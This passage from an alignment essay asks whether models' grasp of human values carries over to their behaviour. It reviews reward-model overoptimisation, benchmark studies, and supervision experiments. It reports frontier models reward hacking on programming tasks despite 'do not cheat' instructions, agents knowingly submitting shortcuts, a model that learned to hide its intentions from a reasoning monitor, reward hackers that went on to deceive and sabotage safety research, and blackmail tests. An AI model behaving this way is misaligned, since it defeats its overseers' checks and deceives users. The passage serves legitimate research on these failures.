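A calculation with invented numbers shows why the window might be narrow. Suppose the two ways of fitting the data disagree about 1% of cases, and that in those cases the recorded rating matches the model of the raters 70% of the time and the model of values 30% of the time. Among 1,000 ratings, ten such cases split seven to three, which favours the model of the raters by a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 (roughly 5 bits of evidence). Among 10,000 ratings there are 100 such cases, and they favour it by (0.7/0.3)⁴⁰, or about 49 bits. Suppose also that the model of values starts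 20 bits ahead, because the system already represents values and that solution is therefore much simpler to reach. The system will then use human values after 1,000 ratings but model the raters after 10,000, so on these assumptions more data of the same kind makes the outcome worse.

Wentworth thinks that if the representation exists, there is a 10–20% chance that training uses it in the right way. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, so his overall estimate is about 10%. He roughly halves this for the long term, because an aligned system would still have to help design its successors and might make ordinary mistakes. He mainly expects failure through deception, which need not be deliberate. People try various training objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, and this favours systems that look good to the people watching.

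A high score on moral questions is good evidence that a model has some representation of what people value, the step to which Wentworth assigns 70%. It is almost no evidence about the step to which he assigns 10–20%, because the answer key to a test of moral judgement consists of what people said. A system that has learned values and a system that has learned what raters say will give the same answers to nearly every question.

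Another contributor to the discussion of Barnett's post reached a similar view by asking how simple each possible goal is for a system that already has a good model of the world. Suppose training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data, with each extra bit of description halving the probability. If the intended goal takes 50 bits to point to and an unwanted goal that fits equally well takes 40, the unwanted one is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. If a better model of the world reduces these to 20 bits and 10, human values become much easier to point to, as Barnett says, but the unwanted goal is still about 1,000 times as likely. On this view, the relative likelihood depends on the difference between the two description lengths, and a model's ability to judge human values is evidence about only one of them. The contributor did not claim to know which goals are simpler.

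Researchers might get around the problem by finding the representation of human values inside the network and using it directly. Wentworth considers this reasonably plausible but notes that nobody knows what sort of mathematical object to look for, so researchers could look straight at the representation without recognising it.

### What benchmarks have measured

Experiments provide evidence on two of the disputed points: whether skill at moral questions is anything more than general ability, and whether models learn values or surface features from people's choices.

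Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the first of these for safety benchmarks in general. They collected the scores of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a standard statistical technique to reduce each model's scores to one number for general capability. They then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with that number. Many correlated closely, including scores on tests of moral knowledge. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

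This is more or less what Soares says he predicted, that ethical questions would be no harder for models than other questions. It also supports Barnett's view in one respect, since it suggests that models used to judge everyday outcomes will keep improving without special effort. But it means a developer can claim less from a high score, because a capable model that will later behave badly would probably score well too. The study's models are now old, and a correlation across models does not show that the same mechanism produces both abilities.

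The *Deep Value Benchmark*, which Ashkinaze and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models learn values or superficial features from people's choices. The researchers show a model a user's choices, in which a value always appears with a superficial feature. For example, the user repeatedly prefers a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informally worded one that promotes justice. The researchers then swap the pairings and ask the model to predict whether the same user would choose a formal option that promotes justice or an informal one that avoids harm. The model will predict the informal option if it has picked up the value and the formal one if it has picked up the style.

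Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Every model scored below chance, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. So the models consistently tended to take the user's choices as being about style. This result doesn't suggest that they couldn't tell avoiding harm from promoting justice, and they would probably give a sensible answer if asked directly.

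This is close to the failure that Wentworth described, in which the data fit two explanations and the system adopts the one its developers did not want. The test is hard because value and style go together perfectly in the examples, which therefore contain no information about which one the user cares about, and people do sometimes choose on style. A score of 50% would have meant that the models favored neither, but they scored 30%, which shows that they tend to favor style when the examples fit both explanations. Developers who train on preference data are relying on models to favor value instead.

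Neither benchmark tests Barnett's claim quite as he states it. To test it, researchers would need cases in which people's first verdicts differ from the ones they reach after a week of study, and would have to score the model against the later verdicts. A model that has only learned what raters say would tend to reproduce the first verdicts. If a model instead predicted the later verdicts, on subjects where its training data contained mostly first verdicts, that would be much better evidence that it could judge outcomes nobody has yet thought about.

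## From judging outcomes to governing behaviour

A model's judgement of outcomes affects behaviour only when developers connect it to a system that acts, which they can do in two ways. They can keep the judge separate from the acting system, as in the power grid example, and search or train for outputs that the judge scores highly. Or they can train the acting system to follow its own judgement of what people would want. Barnett's argument that GPT-4 is a usable judge of everyday outcomes could support either design, but they can fail in different ways. With a separate judge, a search may find outputs that score highly only because the judge is mistaken, while a system trained to follow its own judgement may not do so.

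### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n outputs and uses the one the judge scores highest. If n is 1, the judge has no influence. As n grows, the judge's scores have more influence on which output is used, including any scores that are mistakenly high.

Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and that the judge ranks every harmful output above every acceptable one, but makes no other errors. A harmful output then wins whenever at least one appears among the n candidates, which has probability

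1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

This probability is about 0.16% for the best of 16, 9.5% for the best of 1,000, 63% for the best of 10,000, and nearly 100% for the best of 100,000. The judge is the same in every case and is right on 99.99% of ordinary outputs. If testers checked it on 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, the sample would contain no harmful output about 90% of the time, and they would probably report that the judge was flawless.

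Accuracy on ordinary outputs does give some protection when the search is short. The chance that best-of-n picks a bad output is at most n times the share of bad outputs, so in this example it is at most 0.16% for n = 16. By n = 10,000 the limit reaches 100% and gives no protection. Training against the judge is riskier, because it can push a system towards outputs that the original system would almost never produce, and a test on ordinary outputs doesn't include those.

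A judge with poor average accuracy can also work well for best-of-n if it reliably recognises the best answers, even if it often confuses bad answers with slightly worse ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of reward models that use written marking criteria, makes the same point about training. The damage depends on a proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses, whereas earlier analyses had mostly related it to the proxy's overall error.

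The example is deliberately extreme. To find out how real reward models behave under this kind of search, researchers have to optimise against one and measure how well the results match what people wanted.

### The overoptimisation experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

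The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues measured how hard they had optimised by how far the optimised system had moved from the original one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under the optimised system than under the original. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The best of 16 gives about 1.8, and the best of 1,000 about 5.9.

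They found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d) for best-of-n,

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in gold score over the original system, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. d is the square root of the KL divergence. α sets how quickly the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both are fitted, and their values differ between reward models. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

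The best point to stop optimizing is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of roughly 1,400 samples, and the gain is 1.25 standard deviations. By d = 5, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

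Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then tested its predictions by running the experiment up to n = 60,000.

With a larger proxy reward model, a developer could optimise further before the gold score turned down, and reach a higher peak. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and β fell as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies barely beat chance.

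Two kinds of error explain the shape of the curve. In the first, the proxy equals the truth plus random noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the truth does and both follow a normal distribution, an output that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point above average. More optimisation still helps. In the second, the search reaches outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's rules of thumb stop working. If longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to this second kind of error.

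Gao and colleagues also optimised a larger language model against the same proxy, which resembles keeping today's approval predictor and using it to judge a stronger plan generator. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher score and gained less from the optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging, since the larger model might have exploited the proxy faster. However, the experiment compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

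The experiment also leaves out a source of error that a real scheme would face. The gold model's score is correct by definition, but human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. Optimising against real human ratings could therefore do more damage than the formulas predict.

### Later results on optimising a proxy

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on people's preferences without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers have since shown that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs,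 including best-of-n.

One remedy is to collect new ratings as the system changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a fixed amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β_RL · d · log k to the final gold score. Going from 1 round to 10 therefore adds as much as going from 10 to 100. According to the survey, later work shows a similar pattern, in which retraining slows overoptimisation but each round helps less than the last.

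Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 study had not managed to describe cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gain they could get grew roughly as

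√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. So the permitted optimisation should grow only with the logarithm of the data. If a developer allows less, they miss out on improvement, and if they allow more, they risk overoptimising.

Robustness therefore improves slowly with more data. When data are the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the exact curve is weaker. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, the square-root form fit significantly better than log M.

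The formula assumes that the true values of outputs follow a normal distribution, and that an output's expected value is average when the data contain no information about it. This is probably fine for chat answers. But if the outputs are plans to run a power grid, those least like anything people have rated might be much worse than average, and the formula would then be too optimistic about searching among them.

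The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes exact results for a toy system with only a few possible outputs. When the proxy overrated bad outputs that were rare, optimisation first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error was on an output that was already common, even a tightly limited steering method left the true reward at 0.04 and the proxy reward at 0.87. So limiting how far the system can move from its starting behaviour offers little protection against proxy errors on outputs it already produces often.

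In all these experiments, the researchers could find the peak because they could see the gold score. Developers of a real scheme see only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks. They can pay people to rate samples at intervals and stop optimizing when the ratings fall, but this works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones.

### When the model is its own judge

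In the second design, the acting model is supposed to know what people want and do it. Programming tasks are a good place to check whether it does, because a program often scores the result automatically, and a model can score well without doing what the user asked. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of leading AI models, reported in 2025 that some of them did this often, especially OpenAI's o3. An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, describes the task that was easiest to hack. The model has to speed up a script that trains a neural network while leaving the final weights essentially the same. The scoring program times the script and compares the weights with a reference copy, so a model can cheat by copying the reference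 weights and skipping the training. METR found that models cheated in almost every run of this task.

METR changed the instructions to test whether these models' reward hacking came from misunderstanding the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reports the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It was 95% when METR asked for only the methods that the designer had likely intended. It was 70% when METR explained that Stanford researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts. It doesn't take a subtle grasp of human values to understand from "Please do not cheat" that the user objects to cheating.

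Newer experiments give more direct evidence of what the models recognised. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two automated judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking. Another model read what the agents wrote during those runs and found that in 404 of them (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway.

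However, in 291 of those 404 runs, the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy and may have believed that the user would be happy with it. In the other 113, about 17% of all the hacking runs, the agent expressed doubts about the method but used it anyway. These are the clearest cases of a judgement failing to govern an action. Much of the cheating may therefore come from a poor sense of what counts as cheating, which better judgement could fix, but some of it evidently does not. A prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.6 percentage points, a small effect that might have been chance.

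*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found similar behaviour in games. Some models acknowledged the rules and dismissed the legitimate options in their written reasoning, then broke the rules. A model that had hacked once nearly always did so again, which is hard to put down to chance.

Models also differ a good deal in how often they hack. In four scenarios adapted from earlier tests, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that o3 hacked by far the most, often when told not to, and that Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models could surely explain what cheating is, so the differences probably come mainly from the tendencies each acquired in training. The problem also continued after 2025. Rogero cites a METR report from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on tasks from an early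 version of one benchmark.

Training could produce this if a model correctly judges a shortcut to be illegitimate but the scoring program cannot distinguish it from a legitimate solution. Each time the model takes the shortcut and scores well, training strengthens whatever led it to do so. The model's judgement has no effect on the score, so training does nothing to make its behaviour depend on that judgement. The second design therefore has the same difficulty as the first, because developers have to train the model to follow its judgement using some outside measure, which is also a proxy.

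### An experiment on good answers and good actions

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether a model taught to choose well on paper would also act well. Midtraining is an extra stage between the first training on large amounts of text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant or reasoner. The idea is that a model learns how AI systems behave partly from what it reads about them, so reading about well-behaved ones might make it behave well.

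The researchers started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens (words or word fragments), in which AI systems face a choice and take the aligned action. They trained the second on the same number of documents in which the systems take the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have masked the effect. The three versions had about equal general abilities.

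The first evaluation used multiple-choice questions about fictional situations, each asking the model to choose between a more aligned and a more misaligned action. As expected, the version trained on documents about aligned systems scored highest and the version trained on documents about misaligned systems scored lowest. In earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who created the documents, the corresponding scores were about 75% and 60%. OpenAI found a smaller gap and much higher scores for all three versions. The gap was even smaller on textbook questions, which resembled the documents slightly less.

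The researchers then ran seven chat evaluations. One continued real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception, and another tested whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, the two versions trained on extra documents scored about the same. The version trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, and the version trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither, so training on documents about alignment at all may have mattered more than whether those documents were aligned or misaligned.

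The agentic evaluations required the model to carry out tasks. Some tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, as a proxy for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Others used programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The version trained on aligned documents did best on two evaluations and worst on another. Averaged over all of them, the three versions did not differ significantly.

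In this experiment, differences in the models' answers did not carry over to their actions. The model with the worst answers acted no worse than the others, so the multiple-choice scores were poor evidence of either good or bad conduct.

The agentic evaluations tested actions rather than answers, and they were also much less like the training documents than the first evaluations were. The effect may have faded because of the change in format, the difference from the documents, or both. To find out which, researchers could write multiple-choice questions about the agentic tasks, or build agentic tasks around the situations in the documents. OpenAI also describes the results as preliminary. Training on 340 million tokens may not be enough, and other kinds of document might work better. Still, the later training seems to have had a stronger effect than the stories, since scores on every chat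 evaluation except blackmail improved during it.

### The case that present models already act well

People who are more optimistic about alignment object that this attention to cheating overlooks how present models usually behave. When someone asks a model to fix a program or translate a letter, it does the work, which is more than showing that it understands the request. At least in a simple behavioural sense, this looks like wanting to help. If a stranger helped you in an emergency, you would conclude that they probably cared about you a little. You wouldn't insist that they had only shown that they understood how caring people behave, or that they might be building a good reputation as part of a plan to gain power.

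People who make this argument usually admit that the evidence is not very strong, because future systems may be much harder to align. But they think it still counts as evidence, and they ask what would change sceptics' minds, short of a complete account of the model's inner workings.

One sceptic answered that a good theoretical argument would be enough. For example, animals tend to care about their offspring because genes that produced indifferent parents would have been less likely to survive. Optimists were surprised, since sceptics tend to reject this sort of rough argument when it concerns AI. Training also selects for helpful behaviour, arguably more directly than evolution selects for anything. The sceptic replied that the evolutionary argument depends on the selection continuing. A capable AI system could change its own situation, including the pressures on it, and the argument would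 then no longer apply.

The optimists are right that following instructions is better evidence than passing a quiz, because it is evidence about behaviour. Training has clearly given these models a real tendency to do what people ask. But the comparison with the stranger is weaker than it looks. We know enough about people to say that very few of those who help in an emergency are carrying out a long-term plan, and we have no such background knowledge about AI systems. The stranger also wasn't trained by being rewarded for displays of helpfulness, as the models were.

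Ordinary requests are also easy cases. A model that tends to do what users intend will translate the letter, and so will a model that tends to do whatever scores well. The table gives invented probabilities, starting from 0.5, that a model tends to do what the user intends even when something else would score better.

| Observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability afterwards |
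|---|---|---|---|
| Completes an ordinary request | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Declines an easy shortcut after being told not to cheat | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Takes the shortcut after being told not to cheat | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

This is why METR's results are compatible with millions of satisfied users. The users mostly saw cases where the score and the intention agreed, while METR looked for cases where they didn't. METR's results don't show that the models never care what users want, because a model that hacks programming tasks with automatic scoring may behave very well elsewhere. Severe misbehaviour seems to be much rarer in real programming sessions. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce, which checked transcripts of such sessions for lying about success and for weakening checks, and judged that nearly 2% were severe.

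### Evidence of a robust disposition

If a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another, a developer has to test it in the settings where the scheme will rely on the disposition. In an example from Anthropic, which Rogero also describes, a model that had learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats, but not from more complex tasks. Anyone who had tested the model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the training had worked.

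The test tasks also need to vary in difficulty. Rogero reports that models that do not hack standard tasks may start doing so on harder versions, and that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. A model might well prefer honest methods but abandon them whenever they fail, and tests that it can solve honestly would not reveal this. The impossible programming problems in OpenAI's study could reveal it, but a model that behaves well on them has shown only that it will give up honestly on programming problems.

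Repeating the same kind of test provides only fairly limited assurance. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would allow 3,000 failures over a million similar tasks. This bound applies only to tasks like those in the trials. An agent that keeps trying until something works will also encounter more unusual options than one that stops after its first attempt, much as best-of-n sampling produces rarer outputs when n is large.

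A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training discouraged. Some critics consider jailbreaks decisive, arguing that a model never really held its apparent values if a few paragraphs of text can turn it against them. Others reply that this standard is too strict, since people may also say terrible things under enough manipulation, and a complete AI system can include separate parts that detect when something has gone wrong. How much jailbreaks matter depends on the scheme. A system that strangers can message has to behave well under deliberate attack, but ordinary reliability may be enough for one that only reads sensor data from a power grid, provided that nobody can tamper with the data.

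The most informative experiments change what a model believes and test whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Rogero describes one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. They trained o3 to believe that its users and developers wanted one thing and that the grading program would reward another. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as its original training progressed. Testing whether o3 could say what users wanted would not have shown which of these beliefs it would act on.

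A model that can recognise tests weakens all behavioural evidence, because it may behave well only when it detects a test. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, as the researchers did with the agents that questioned their own shortcuts, but they have to be careful about penalising what they find there. Rogero cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training signal. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking.

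## When a more capable system demands a different ability

The approval predictor in the power grid example has to predict approval however long the plans become. For short plans, it mainly needs to know what people like. For a 10,000-step plan that no engineer can follow, it also has to work out what the plan would do and how people would react if they understood it. Its score on the short plans is weak evidence that it can do this.

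The ability needed to check work also depends on who produced it. An accountant reviewing a colleague's books can redo the sums, and if the totals differ, the two of them can find the mistake. A trainee reviewing a brilliant accountant's books will find entries that look strange, but won't know which are errors and which are correct treatments that trainees have not yet learned. So a claim that a model can review code is incomplete unless it specifies who or what wrote the code.

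### Four ways the task can change

The inputs may get harder. Suppose that a judge understands each step of a plan correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps, and that any misunderstanding spoils its verdict. It will judge 99% of ten-step plans soundly, but only 37% of 1,000-step plans and about 1 in 22,000 of the 10,000-step plans. The judge would probably do better on real plans, because many misunderstandings don't matter, but a test on ten-step plans cannot show how much better.

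There may also be no ground truth, meaning that nobody has the correct answers. Developers then can't train the judge on correct labels or measure how often it is wrong.

A third change is a wider gap between the supervisor and the system it supervises. This differs from harder inputs, because an exam question is equally hard whoever wrote it. If developers keep today's predictor while the plan generator improves, even short plans will come to depend on ideas that the predictor lacks.

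Finally, the supervised system may have an incentive to mislead. Suppose a supervisor can check 90% of a plan. If the system is honest and its mistakes fall at random, the supervisor will catch about 90% of them. If the system is optimized to get a bad plan approved and can identify the unchecked 10%, the supervisor may catch none. This can happen without scheming, because ordinary training on people's ratings already rewards hiding faults.

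The four changes often occur together, but they can occur separately. A computer program can verify a formal mathematical proof step by step even if the proof is very long and its author is dishonest or far cleverer than the reader, because the rules of the proof system supply the ground truth. No comparable rules determine whether informed people would approve of something, so researchers have built experiments that imitate the future task. Each experiment reproduces some of the changes.

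### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed using the models of the time to study how to supervise more capable systems. Researchers pick a task where a model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts judge the result. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups.

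Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated research and social media posts about health. She asked whether people without medical training could get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or a medical book.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the full design. Scalable oversight covers methods that help a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable system. The non-experts may prompt the model or retrain it, but they may not use anything an expert has said or written. They stop when they are convinced that the model is reliable, and the experts check the results only after that. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers change the method and start again. The researchers hope to find a method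 that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because no experts will be able to check a superhuman system.

Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One group answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional subjects. Another answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. People working with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. Each group had five members, but the results exclude one from each who outscored the model unaided. Excluding them is defensible, since someone who can outscore the model isn't a non-expert, but it leaves only four people per task.

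This design reproduces the gap between supervisor and supervised, and it withholds the ground truth from the participants but not from the researchers. But the gap is mild. The people with five minutes per question knew how to read a story and only lacked time. The model was unreliable but had no particular incentive to mislead them, and some human could answer every question.

One sceptic doubted that even the full version would succeed, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who knows what she wants from a contract has to work with a lawyer who knows the law but not her aims, and together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner with legal expertise would. A supporter answered that a business owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well, and that AI assistance could supply something like that year of study. Another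 critic objected to using the design for moral questions. If ordinary people and supposed moral experts disagree, neither side is necessarily wrong, so the experts' verdict can't be treated as the correct answer. This objection applies much more to the approval predictor than to medical advice.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model to study what happens when a strong model learns from labels that are often wrong. The strong model might copy the errors, or it might do better than the labels it learned from, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The second outcome could occur because the strong model may already have a good grasp of the task from its first stage of training, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

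The experiment needs three training runs. In the first, the researchers train the small model on correct answers and have it label some new examples. This is the weak supervisor. They then train the strong model on those labels, which makes it the student. Lastly, they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find the ceiling that it could reach with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered is

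PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means that it is worse. PGR measures how much of the gap the student closes, not how reliable the student is, so in this example a student with a perfect PGR of 1 would still get one question in five wrong. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, so nobody could calculate it for a task whose answers are unknown. Where the answers are known, PGR is a convenient score, and Anthropic has since used weak-to-strong training as a test problem for automated alignment research.

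Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. When they simply trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the model had to do | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Classify text on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
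| Chess puzzles | Give the best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which of two answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The reward modelling task, which is the closest to the approval predictor, had the worst results. On chess, a given supervisor's performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student became stronger, whereas on the language benchmarks it rose with student size.

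The researchers then tried to help the student overrule its supervisor when the supervisor was wrong. Their confidence loss replaces the weak label, as the target for training, with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · the student's own verdict,

where the student's verdict counts as 0 or 1 and α is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student thinks it is true, the target becomes 0.65, and training now pushes the student towards "true". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

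Training in stages, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, helped on chess but brought only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on reward modelling. On reward modelling, PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without being shown which answers people had preferred.

Burns and colleagues could have gained more by stopping the training at the right moment. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. But finding the best moment requires checking the student against correct answers, which they describe as cheating. With this cheat and the extra practice, PGR on reward modelling reached 30 to 40%. A developer without correct answers could not make this check, just as they would not have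 the gold score that Gao and colleagues used in their experiments.

### How the analogy with human supervisors breaks down

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiment and people supervising superhuman models. The more serious is that the student models in the experiment were rather bad at predicting their supervisors, which were small language models, while future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. A future model trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict the raters, mistakes included, as Wentworth feared. The students had no prior training in predicting small language models, and larger students even agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

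They tested how much this mattered by stating the weak supervisor's answer in each prompt, so the student could match the supervisor's labels by copying. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though some tasks still did much better than that average. I think this is the most important result in the paper. The test is extreme, since no real prompt would include the supervisor's answer, but it shows that the success on the language benchmarks depended on the student's difficulty in imitating the supervisor, which greater capability could well remove.

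The kind of error in the labels matters for the same reason. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong at random. Among 1,000 similar questions, about 600 labels are still correct, and a student can learn the rule from them. But if the supervisor is wrong about every question of a certain type, and the student can recognise that type, it can learn the mistake as easily as anything else. The researchers compared sets of labels with the same overall accuracy but different patterns of error, and the student's results varied widely. Human errors are often systematic, for example when people prefer an answer because it sounds confident.

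The second difference is that the models' training text included people discussing science, ethics and chess, so it in effect contained examples of good human performance on tasks like these. No text contains examples of superhuman judgement, so a superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues checked this by using a much weaker image classifier to supervise image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The PGR was still around 50%. So the method can draw out knowledge that nobody expressed in a model's training data, at least for recognising objects in photographs.

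Of the four changes, the experiment reproduces only the wide gap and the lack of correct answers for the student. Its test questions were no harder than those the supervisor had learned from. The strong model also had no reason to mislead, and the researchers acknowledge that their plan assumes this. They expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to be intelligent but without long-term goals. They leave for later work whether a reward model trained this way would stay accurate under optimisation pressure, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues give some reason to worry that it would not.

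### Where weak-to-strong methods still fall short

Work since 2025 has added one of the missing changes, a shift in the inputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied weak supervisors labelling examples unlike those they had learned from. Plain weak-to-strong training failed, often leaving the student worse than its supervisors. Their method trains the student on a combination of several weak models, learning during training how much weight to give each. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on the shifted tasks and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. The method helps only if at least one supervisor is still fairly good after the shift.

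Others try to decide which individual labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) claims that doing this lets the student almost match a model trained on correct answers. It also says that the gap between the two persisted in earlier work, and that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise the student when the inputs shift.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly. When it probably can, they use its own answer as the label instead of the supervisor's. The table gives some of their results, as PGR in percent, for a 14-billion-parameter student supervised by either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter model. SciQ contains science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

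| Benchmark and supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| SciQ, 1.8 billion | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| BoolQ, 1.8 billion | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |

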